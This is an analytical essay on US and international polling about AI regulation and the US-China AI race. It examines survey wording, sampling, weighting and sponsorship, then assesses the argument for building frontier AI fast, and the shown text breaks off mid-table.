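Support for a ban also depends on the alternative offered. In the same poll, 57 percent would ban local data centres if the only other choice was to allow them without AI rules. When the institute kept the wording of the ban but changed the alternative to data centres with safety rules, support for the ban fell to 38 percent. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safeguards to the ban by 66 to 21. Many of those who chose a ban seem to have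 been rejecting an unregulated industry.

Answers about who should be in charge of AI also depend on the question. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a survey of American attitudes to AI governance, found that respondents rated US dominance in AI as very important and strongly disliked the prospect of Chinese dominance. But when they chose among six kinds of institution to manage advanced AI, they favoured multinational and public-private partnerships. Based on the ratings alone, we would have expected them to choose the US government.

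The effect of naming China is harder to measure because few pollsters ask the same question with and without the name. Even reports of a single poll can differ on whether it named China. Ortutay and Sanders describe one of the goals in an AP-NORC poll as competing with China, but Labow, writing for AP-NORC, calls it competition with other countries. Change Research found majority support for stricter rules both when it mentioned China and when it mentioned only companies' competitiveness, but it asked the two questions a year apart.

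A question from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, is much more favourable to the race argument. Forty-three percent agreed that the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI would be a greater risk to safety than rapid AI development in the United States. The question refers to the party rather than the country and presents Chinese leadership as a safety risk in itself. Someone worried about safety can therefore support rapid American development, whereas most trade-off questions make safety the reason to slow down.

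Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, heard a reason for this kind of answer in discussions with voters in August. Some conservative men worried that nothing would make China regulate itself if the United States did. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. A poll that offered them only a choice between American rules and an American lead would count them as supporters of the race, even though they preferred an agreement.

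The last difference is whether the poll offers "not sure" as an answer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right and 16 percent were not sure. A month earlier, 33 percent of Fox's respondents had called the pace about right and 1 percent did not know. The middle and unsure answers add up to 35 percent in Pew's poll and 34 percent in Fox's. This suggests people without a view choose the middle answer when they aren't offered "not sure". The two polls differ in other ways, so the match could be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to read "about right" as satisfaction with the pace.

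### Who answers, and how precisely

AP-NORC and Pew use probability panels, but YouGov's panel consists of volunteers. To compensate, YouGov draws a random target sample from the adult population, then picks panel members who match those people on key demographic traits (Zhang and Dafoe, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). This corrects for a panel with too many graduates or too few pensioners. But people who sign up for online surveys may still be more comfortable with AI than others of the same age and education.

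Random selection also gives the margin of error its meaning. In a simple random sample, where every adult has the same chance of selection, the margin at the usual 95 percent confidence level is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is largest when p is one half. For AP-NORC's 2,140 adults it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25/2,140) = 0.021, or about 2.1 percentage points. But AP-NORC reports 2.9.

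The main reason is weighting. Some groups answer surveys less often than others, so pollsters count their answers more heavily. Suppose a group makes up 40 percent of the population but only 20 of 100 respondents. Each of those 20 gets a weight of 2, and each of the other 80 gets a weight of 0.75. The 20 people's answers now count for 40 percent of the result, so a few unusual answers among them can shift it. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives 100²/125 = 80, which means the 100 weighted interviews are as informative as 80 unweighted ones.

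The same reasoning in reverse gives the effective sample size of AP-NORC's poll. Its margin of error is about 1.37 times the simple one, and 1.37 squared is about 1.87. Dividing the sample of 2,140 by 1.87 gives roughly 1,140 people.

Not every pollster makes this adjustment. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a margin of 2.2 points for a weighted survey of 2,000 adults, which is the figure for a simple random sample of that size. Judged by its margin, this survey would look more precise than AP-NORC's, which had more respondents. The AI Policy Institute reports 4.2 points for its 1,007 voters, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of that size. The larger margin better reflects the survey's uncertainty, although no formula based on random selection fully applies to the institute's volunteer panels.

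A poll's margin of error doesn't account for the effect of question wording. Interviewing more people would not have told AP-NORC how they would have answered Quinnipiac's question.

### Who pays for the question

Many AI polls come from organisations that want a particular answer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the Bryson Gillette survey, in which nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members include actors and musicians worried about AI replacing them. The poll found more support for AI safeguards and copyright protection than for leading China in technology.

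A sponsor can influence a poll's result without falsifying anything, because it can choose the questions. The AI Policy Institute asked about government oversight in eight ways and found support between 59 and 78 percent, a clear majority every time. It deserves credit for publishing the full range and wording. It also says that its central questions presented the counterargument to regulation, but the question that produced the 78 percent did not. That question asked about rules to prevent bioweapons and loss of human control, and mentioned no drawbacks. The 59 percent came from a question about government testing that included critics' warning of slower American development. The warning may not be the whole reason for the lower figure, since a formal review process had 65 percent support in a question with a similar warning.

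The institute got its most lopsided results when it asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. Eighty-four percent agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. That statement contains two claims, so a voter who accepts only one can't answer accurately. Survey researchers have also long known that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read.

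Quinnipiac, which has no obvious stake in the issue, found that 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. That is more support than the institute's poll found for mandatory safeguards. The sponsor's interest is therefore a poor explanation for the broad finding that Americans want safety rules, but it is a good reason to be careful with any single percentage.

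The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI, so their support did not depend on hearing only the arguments for regulation.

### Experiments on how to describe the race

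Comparing published polls can only suggest how wording affects answers. An experiment can measure the effect, because when randomly assigned groups read different versions of a text, any difference in their answers beyond chance must come from the text.

Zhang and Dafoe ran such an experiment on the race with China in June 2018, with 2,000 American adults from YouGov's panel. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their fuller report, describes it. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

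- The nationalist article quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
- The war-risk article quoted Elon Musk and warned that the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then considered two statements. One favoured more investment in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other favoured working hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

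The nationalist article and Hawking's common-humanity article changed little. Musk's war-risk article reduced agreement with military investment, by 27 percent according to the chapter, though the scale is unclear. Oddly, Hawking's article contained the same warning but had no similar effect. People may have trusted Musk more, or the appeal to humanity may have weakened Hawking's message. The result could also be luck, because testing three articles on two statements gave the researchers six chances to find an effect.

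More basically, the experiment cannot show whether calling the competition a race changes anyone's mind, because even the people who read no article had been told in the introduction that an arms race was beginning. The nationalist article may have failed to change people's views because the introduction had already influenced them. The survey also predates ChatGPT by more than four years.

The form of a question also affects answers about who is ahead. In the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked each person to rate AI research in either the United States or China, chosen at random. Forty-six percent rated the United States above average or best in the world, and 52 percent rated China that way. When Pew asked for a direct comparison in 2026, three times as many people said China was ahead as said the United States was. Opinion may have changed in the eight years between the surveys, but a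 direct comparison can also turn a slight difference in impressions into a large majority among those who choose a side.

More recent experiments leave the main question open. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) randomly varied the features of regulatory packages in seven countries and found that people on average preferred safety to innovation, but it did not test safety against a lead over China. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* tested the race more directly. It asked 42 members of a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk, to estimate the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being a president whose advisers report a Chinese AI breakthrough. With about 21 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 0.6 standard deviations,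 so the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. It also measured what people expected to happen, which may differ from what they want.

### Strength of feeling, and votes

A poll counts a person who has worried about AI for years the same as one who first considered it during the interview. To learn how firmly people hold their views, researchers would have to interview the same people again, or give them counterarguments and see who changes their mind.

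Party loyalty may shape these views. YouGov (2026) found in late May and early June that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October, the figures in the Economist/YouGov poll were 82 and 59 percent, widening the gap from 5 points to 23. President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown in September, and Democrats had begun to use this against the administration in the midterm campaign. Some voters may have followed their party, but the October figures cover only registered voters, which could account for part of the change.

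People can think AI is moving "too fast" and still support developing it. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey that has asked 11 new people every day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30 before June 2026, but remained positive. The respondents were volunteers from an online research platform, so the trend is more reliable than the level.

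The effect on elections is even less certain. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported before the midterms that 58 percent of voters opposed companies building superintelligence, and suggested that such fears could influence who controlled Congress. But a voter can oppose superintelligence and still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration. The AI Policy Institute found that 74 percent expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this was a prediction about politics in general and is weak evidence of how they would vote themselves. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Voters who trust neither party on AI may care a great deal about the issue and still not choose a party because of it.

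## What do people in China and other countries think?

In much of the world, more people think China is ahead in AI than think the United States is. The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, for a report published in June 2026. Dahlkamp (2026) reported in *People around the world see a winner on AI* that respondents in 11 of the countries, including Canada, France and the United Kingdom, put China first. Respondents in Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States put the United States first.

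### Ahead on capability, behind on trust

Wilkins's *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* gives results for five of the countries. The last column of the table leaves out people who named neither side.

| Country | US is ahead | China is ahead | China's share among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 24% | 32% |
| Mexico | 36% | 49% | 58% |
| Canada | 27% | 40% | 60% |
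| France | 27% | 40% | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 26% | 44% | 63% |

In Germany, 23 percent thought the United States was ahead, the lowest share in any country surveyed. Fewer than half of people in Mexico, Canada, France and Britain put China ahead, although Constantin (2026), in *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, wrote that a "clear majority" did in each of the 11 countries. A third of Canadians named neither country.

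The American figures are close to those in TechNet's 2025 poll, but Pew Research Center found the reverse in the same month as Public First's report, with far more Americans naming China. If American answers can differ this much between polls, Canadian and French answers may vary just as much.

Public First also measured net trust in each country's AI (the share of people who trust it minus the share who distrust it). Japan scored +22, the United States +16 and China −8 (Chen, 2026, *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*). Few people outside Japan have likely used a Japanese model, so the scores probably reflect each country's reputation more than experience of its technology.

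If victory means that most of the world uses American technology, as David Sacks proposed, allies would share in it only as customers. They would get AI they trust more than China's, but they would depend on a government that some of them no longer trust. In the Lowy Institute's *2026 Report* (2026), 31 percent of Australians trusted the United States at least somewhat to act responsibly in the world, down from 56 percent in 2024. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) describes a similar shift in a survey of 36 countries. But in the median country, only 26 percent said China's government respects its people's personal freedoms, and more said so of the American government. The claim that an American lead protects freedom may therefore still persuade people abroad who otherwise think less of the United States than they used to.

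Many of them are more worried about AI than about the rivalry. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of Public First's respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it above geopolitical rivalries. Flanders-China's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports that Public First also found majority support "in nearly every country" for a pause on AI development. This is weak evidence that allies would want the United States to stop alone, because people who support a pause may assume China would pause too.

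### Rules for AI in seven countries

The experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, allows a direct comparison of Chinese and American preferences. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between packages whose features varied at random, a method called conjoint design.

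Each package was a proposal for regulating AI, with three features:

- its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation
- either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules
- the rules would apply at either the national or the international level

That makes eight possible packages. Each respondent saw nine pairs of packages, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and picked one from each pair.

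If a respondent picks national safety rules written by firms over international innovation rules written by governments, any of the three features could be the reason, so we learn little from a single choice. But the experiment assigned the features at random and collected more than 256,000 evaluations of packages. On average, the safety packages therefore had the same mix of authors and of national and international rules as the innovation packages. If people chose the safety packages more often, safety must be the reason. The effect of a feature is the difference, in percentage points, between how often people chose packages with that feature and how often they chose packages with the alternative.

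The table gives these effects by country. A positive number means people preferred the first option in the column heading, and an asterisk marks an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
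| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |

Americans cared mostly about the purpose of the rules, while Chinese respondents cared mostly about who wrote them. The study estimates that Chinese respondents would choose national rules written by the government to promote innovation in 57 percent of the comparisons that included them, and Americans would choose them in 43 percent. For national rules written by firms to protect safety, the estimates are 47 percent in China and 57 percent in the United States.

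Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in the other six countries that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.59 on a seven-point scale. They seem to want the state to regulate AI but to have little preference between safety and innovation as the aim. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on technology-driven growth. Another possibility is that Chinese respondents assume the state will look after safety whatever the stated purpose of the rules, in which case the small effect would not mean that they care little about safety.

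No question in the study was about the race between China and the United States. The first column therefore measures willingness to trade safety for progress, not for winning the race. Someone can favour innovation because they want better hospitals, without caring which country comes first.

### Chinese views of AI and of the United States

Other surveys find that people in China are much more comfortable with AI. In an Edelman poll (*Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows*, 2025), 87 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 39 percent in Germany, 36 percent in the United Kingdom and 32 percent in the United States. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (*Survey*, 2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities, and 80 percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm.

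In *Survey*, 85 percent of the same students agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI. Few people in China seem to want development to stop, however. After an open letter in 2023 called for a pause on the largest AI models, the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research group, asked a Chinese sample about the idea. Twenty-seven percent supported pausing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and 6 percent supported pausing all research on large models. In American polls by YouGov, about 60 percent supported a pause on some kinds of AI development. Yet 91 percent of the Chinese sample wanted a mandatory ethics and safety framework for large models used in social services. These results are old for such a fast-changing field, but they fit the 2025 experiment.

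The best evidence on the rivalry itself covers technology and power in general. Smeltz and Dong compare a 2025 telephone survey of 1,002 Chinese adults with American surveys by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs in *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*. Seventy-six percent of the Chinese respondents called technology and innovation a very important source of their country's influence, as did 62 percent of Americans. Among the Chinese respondents, 41 percent wanted China to be the dominant world leader, 48 percent wanted it to share leadership and 11 percent wanted it to have no leading role. When the Council last asked Americans, in 2023, 22 percent wanted the United States to be dominant and 66 percent wanted it to share leadership.

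People can want their country to dominate and still want it to work with the other side. Sixty-one percent of the Chinese respondents wanted to cooperate with the United States when possible and limit its influence when necessary, and 60 percent of Americans wanted the same approach to China. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, report that only 17 percent of the Chinese respondents saw the United States as a friend.

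The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* found the same mixture in an online survey of 2,506 people that ended on 1 January 2026. Seventy-three percent called the United States a threat to China's national security, but 68 percent said the two countries had a common interest in technological innovation. The 68 percent does not measure support for an agreement on AI, because respondents might have been thinking of joint research or of buying American chips. Nick Zeller, one of the researchers, said the Chinese public sees itself as living in a "G2 world", in which only China and the United States count, according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026).

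### How far to trust Chinese surveys

Because of censorship, some people surveyed may hide opinions that they think the government would dislike. Others answer honestly but have heard mostly the official side, and anonymity cannot correct for that. In The Star's *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry and Russian, North Korean allies?* (2025), experts say that the public takes major cues from political leaders and state media but does not follow them blindly. The Carter Center made a similar point in *New Chinese Public Opinion Survey*, taking the contradictions in the answers as a sign that the interviewers had reached "real humans".

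The wish to please officials may affect some answers more than others. It could easily explain the strong Chinese preference for government over firms, although a conjoint design makes it safer to choose firms, because someone who picks a package written by firms could have liked its other features. Obedience is a less likely explanation for the 41 percent who want China to dominate. Smeltz and Dong note that Beijing has lately dropped its combative language and talks of a "shared future for mankind", so a respondent who wanted only to please officials would have chosen shared leadership.

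A tendency to agree with survey statements may also inflate support for almost anything. Chinese respondents to the seven-country study rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI, Chinese respondents tended to approve of defences that destroy enemy units without human involvement, but also to agree that machines must never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The conjoint results avoid this problem because respondents had to choose between options, so they are more useful than Edelman's finding that 87 percent say they trust AI.

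The Carter Center's later survey and the seven-country study both drew on online panels, which tend to miss people with little education. In the seven-country study, 46 percent of the Chinese respondents had a university degree or expected to get one, far more than in the population. Weighting is meant to correct this, but no Chinese respondent had a weight below 0.75, so this group must still have made up at least a third of the weighted sample. Across all seven countries, people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs favoured safety less than others did and favoured government authority more, by 8 or 9 points in each case. A less educated Chinese sample might therefore have looked more like the other countries. But if many people in that elite group were Chinese, these differences could reflect nationality rather than education or status.

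The telephone survey called random numbers, so it didn't rely on volunteers. But its 1,002 interviews came from a list of 91,806 numbers, and people who agree to discuss foreign policy with a stranger on the phone may be unusual. After weighting, the sample was about as informative as 566 interviews from a simple random sample, with a margin of error of 4.1 points. That is precise enough to show that support for dominance was higher in China than in the United States, but not whether more Chinese people prefer dominance or shared leadership.

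### Choosing a side, or neither

Most countries have no realistic chance of winning the race between the United States and China. Their governments can rely on one side's AI, try to build their own, or press both sides to accept common rules. Most of the evidence on which option their citizens prefer is indirect.

The evidence is best for common rules. In the seven-country study, people in Germany, Britain, India, Brazil and South Africa all preferred international rules to national ones. This was the only one of the three features on which Indians had a clear preference. Most Indians in the Public First poll considered the United States the leader in AI, so they can apparently think highly of American AI and still want rules that many countries agree on. But the preference for international rules is weak. In Britain, the purpose of the rules mattered more than six times as much as whether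 they were national or international.

Many people also trust their own government to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports an average of 54 percent across the countries it covers, compared with 31 percent in the United States. This gives governments some room to make their own rules without following Washington, but it does not show that voters would pay for a national AI industry. The high trust in Japanese AI is a little more encouraging for countries that want to build their own AI, since it suggests that people would accept a supplier outside the United States and China if its models were good enough.

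Europeans may also feel less urge to compete because they expect less from AI. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which Western publics were among the most worried. But in 34 of those countries, more adults felt positive about AI than negative, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. The Public First poll found a similar pattern, according to GZERO Media, with the United States and Canada the most pessimistic about what AI will do to society and Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil the most hopeful.

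Party politics seems to matter less outside the United States. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey by the pollster Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. Their attitudes to AI varied with geography rather than ideology. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found that left-wing and right-wing respondents wanted much the same rules.

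### Whose wish is it to win?

People in China also want their country to lead, and the leadership surveys suggest that this wish is stronger there than in the United States. Support for dominance was nearly twice as high in China, though the comparison is rough because the American question was asked two years earlier and the Chinese respondents were speaking to an interviewer. Among Americans, 36 percent of Republicans wanted their country to dominate, which is close to the Chinese figure, compared with 16 percent of Democrats.

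People in great powers may want to win the race because their country could. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest something like this, noting that China and the United States are the only two countries in their study where people did not prefer international rules. Their results support this explanation only partly, because Chinese respondents clearly preferred national rules while Americans were indifferent between national and international ones. The American result is about as far from China's as from Germany's, and the difference between Americans and Britons is small enough to be due to chance. Two countries are also too few to separate the effect of being a great power from the other ways China and the United States differ from the rest.

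Americans' views on safety are very different from those of people in China. Americans put safety ahead of innovation almost as strongly as Germans and Britons do, and they trust AI even less than Germans and Britons. An American politician who calls for a faster race is therefore speaking to a public that shares some of China's ambition to lead but is wary of AI, as Europeans are. As far as these surveys show, Chinese leaders face less of that resistance at home.

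## Does competition with China justify building frontier AI fast?

Polls show how many people accept the argument for speed, but not whether the argument is sound. Politicians and executives tend to give it in a sentence and leave most of the reasoning out. In full, it has five premises:

1. The country that leads in AI gains great power.
2. China will get there first if the United States slows down.
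3. A Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one.
4. Building faster at home is what keeps the American lead.
5. The danger that haste adds is smaller than the danger it avoids.

The argument needs all five. Someone who fears a Chinese lead can still oppose building frontier AI fast, either because they think other measures would keep the American lead or because they think rushing is too dangerous.

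### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now invests in AI, made an influential version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. One of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, is about the rivalry with China.

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to work like billions of automated scientists, who would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. His precedent was the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. In an intelligence explosion, where AI builds better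 AI faster and faster, he thought a lead of a few months might be enough.

China looked weak in AI in 2024, but Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that it could catch up. It could build bigger data centres because it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and it could steal training methods because American labs guarded them badly. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) highlighted his warning that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

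Aschenbrenner took the dangers of haste seriously and wanted a larger lead to reduce them. He argued that with a two-year lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it, for instance by pausing for six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure it could control its AI. A lead of only two months would leave no margin, and the country would rush ahead. He called a safety treaty "fanciful" because in a close race either side could break it and win. He would offer China a deal only once an American victory was certain. Beijing would accept rules on safety and proliferation in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

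China has since become competitive, as Aschenbrenner predicted, but the two-year lead has not appeared. DeepSeek released R1 seven months after his essay. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei estimated that the model underlying R1 performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older. In a letter quoted by the Lowy Institute, Dan Wang wrote at the end of 2025 that China was behind "but not by years". By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, a lead of a few months leaves the United States very little time for safety work.

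Aschenbrenner's plan also makes people safer only if the US government wants to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that he assumed it would, while the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. In early 2025, officials set out to dismiss all probationary federal employees, a group that included most of the government's AI staff. The plan also fails if China attacks the American project before it finishes, a danger that Aschenbrenner acknowledged but did not solve.

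### How much power would the leader gain?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of racing to superintelligence, argues that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. The country's military power would have to increase suddenly, because rivals who saw a gradual rise could keep up or interfere. Its AI would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a rival that could still destroy the country's cities could resist its demands.

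*Against racing to AGI* uses a thought experiment to argue against the idea of a jump. If generations of AI are numbered from 1 upwards, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but still be unable to dominate one at level 29. In that case the size of the gap matters, and arriving first counts for little if the rival arrives soon after. Military strength may also depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which even a very capable AI cannot build without factories.

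Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example illustrates this objection. Iraq was decades behind, and nobody would expect the same result against an army whose weapons were eight months older. He replies that AI would make a lead of months equivalent to one of decades. His argument then depends on a very fast intelligence explosion, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of the AI.

Experts also disagree about whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could upset the nuclear balance, which depends on each side's weapons surviving a first strike. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani,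 who have written on the question for Foreign Affairs, told Luisa Rodriguez that if AI undermines deterrence, it could make one state "unrivalled" in its ability to coerce others. Nobody can test these claims without a war. But Pimpale's and Aschenbrenner's arguments depend mostly on a large lead, which the United States does not seem to have.

A milder version of the premise is much easier to believe. The leader in AI may well gain better weapons, faster science and a richer economy without being able to dominate anyone. The history of the atomic bomb suggests how much such a lead matters. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute observes that the Second World War would have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, but coming second, third or fourth made less difference during the Cold War. The milder version is a good reason to want the lead but a weaker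 reason to take large risks for it, because the country that comes second can recover.

### What happens if the United States slows down

In *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* (Washington Examiner, 2025), J. Michael Waller, an analyst at the Center for Security Policy, wrote that "every delay on our end inadvertently helps Xi's AI advance." He accepts that governments would normally restrain or license a technology that could get out of control, but he thinks doing so is now too risky for the United States.

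The claim equates helping China with letting it win. If the American lead is eight months, a three-month delay for safety testing still leaves a lead of five months. But if the United States alone halted for a long time, China would eventually pass it.

China might also advance more slowly if America did. *Against racing to AGI* cites an argument that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up, partly because a follower can distil the leader's models. If the leader releases fewer new models, a follower that depends on distillation has less to learn from. How much this would slow China is uncertain, because Chinese labs also make their own advances and could keep building data centres.

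Waller also treats China's speed as fixed, but it may depend on what the United States does. If the United States openly declared a race, Chinese leaders could become convinced that they must race too. It is disputed whether they are now trying to reach superintelligence first.

### How much worse would a Chinese lead be?

People who oppose a Chinese lead usually fear that the Communist Party would use it to make authoritarian rule permanent. How much worse that would be than an American lead depends on what an American lead would bring, which could also be bad. Katzke and Futerman argue that the company, project leader or security agency in control of a superintelligence would gain the same decisive advantage over other Americans that the United States gained over China, making a coup far easier. A race makes this more likely because it forces the builders to work quickly and in secret,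 without public input.

Katzke and Futerman nevertheless prefer a world led by the United States, as long as the country remains a liberal democracy. That preference is reasonable, but which country builds a superintelligence makes no difference if it escapes human control.

### Speed at home or denial abroad

The United States can widen its lead by moving faster, by slowing China, or by making its own work harder to copy.

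In January 2025, Amodei made the case for slowing China. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, he argued, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If China couldn't get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a while, and they might make a temporary lead last by using AI to build better AI. Amodei called well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep millions of chips from China. He said smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would find it hard to hide ten or a hundred billion.

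Amodei's company competes with the Chinese firms that the chip controls would hold back. He also wrote that American companies must still have better models, so he was not offering the controls as a substitute for speed. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he argued a year later that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, and that chip controls were part of the answer.

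One of his figures gives a rough idea of how much time denial could buy. He guessed that better methods cut the cost of training a given model by a factor of about four each year. Suppose a Chinese lab knows all the American methods but has only a quarter of the compute. It can train the same model one year later, once the methods have become four times as efficient. With a sixteenth of the compute it needs two years. In general,

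delay in years = log(American compute ÷ Chinese compute) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency).

The formula also shows how speed can defeat its own purpose. If American labs make their methods sixteen times as efficient each year, and the methods leak immediately, a Chinese lab with a quarter of the compute is only six months behind. The gap in ability between the two countries' best models is the same as before, but the Americans have half as long to make theirs safe. Real labs do not share every method or put all their chips into one model, so this example is not a forecast.

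*Situational Awareness* expressed doubt that denial would hold, because China could already make chips that were only two to three times worse for the money than Nvidia's and could afford to buy more of them. Amodei, by contrast, thought Chinese chips would not be competitive soon and that China might not be able to make enough of them.

Washington has also loosened the controls. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reported in January that the United States was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China, which Amodei compared to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". It is hard to argue that American labs have no time for safety rules while the government lets Chinese rivals buy chips that would help them catch up.

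Speed also doesn't help much if the results are easy to steal. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the finished model without paying to train it. *Against racing to AGI* describes five security levels, the highest of which can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching four or five would take much longer than a few months. Until companies reach those levels, faster progress at an American lab may also speed up progress in China.

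Aschenbrenner agreed, and wanted the government to lock down the labs at once. Some people doubt that stolen secrets would be much use without the experience of the engineers who developed them. He replied that Chinese labs already had the engineering skill, and that a spy could pass on the recipe they lacked in an hour-long call.

Tight security also has drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman warn that cutting a project off from outside networks and watching its staff closely could drive away talented researchers, and that concentrating the project in a few places would make it easier to bomb. They see a dilemma, because China can keep up if it is able to steal the work and may turn to force if it isn't.

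Building faster is a poor way to keep a lead when rivals can copy the results within months. The argument for speed is stronger over several years, because a country that stopped improving its models would fall behind however well it guarded them. But this supports steady progress combined with better security and tighter chip controls, rather than building as fast as possible.

### Weighing the two dangers

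Even if speed does protect the lead, it has to be worth the risk. A simple condition captures this. Speed is worth it when

fall in the chance of a rival lead × cost of a rival lead > rise in the chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that building fast cuts the chance of a Chinese lead from 50 to 30 percent, and that such a lead would do 20 units of harm. The expected gain is 0.20 × 20 = 4. Suppose that building fast also raises the chance of catastrophe from 6 to 10 percent, and that a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. The expected loss is 0.04 × 100 = 4. The gain and loss are equal, so a small change in any of these numbers would make one larger than the other.

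| What changes in the example | Harm avoided | Harm added | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| Leaks help China, so speed cuts its chance of leading only to 35% | 3 | 4 | Slower |
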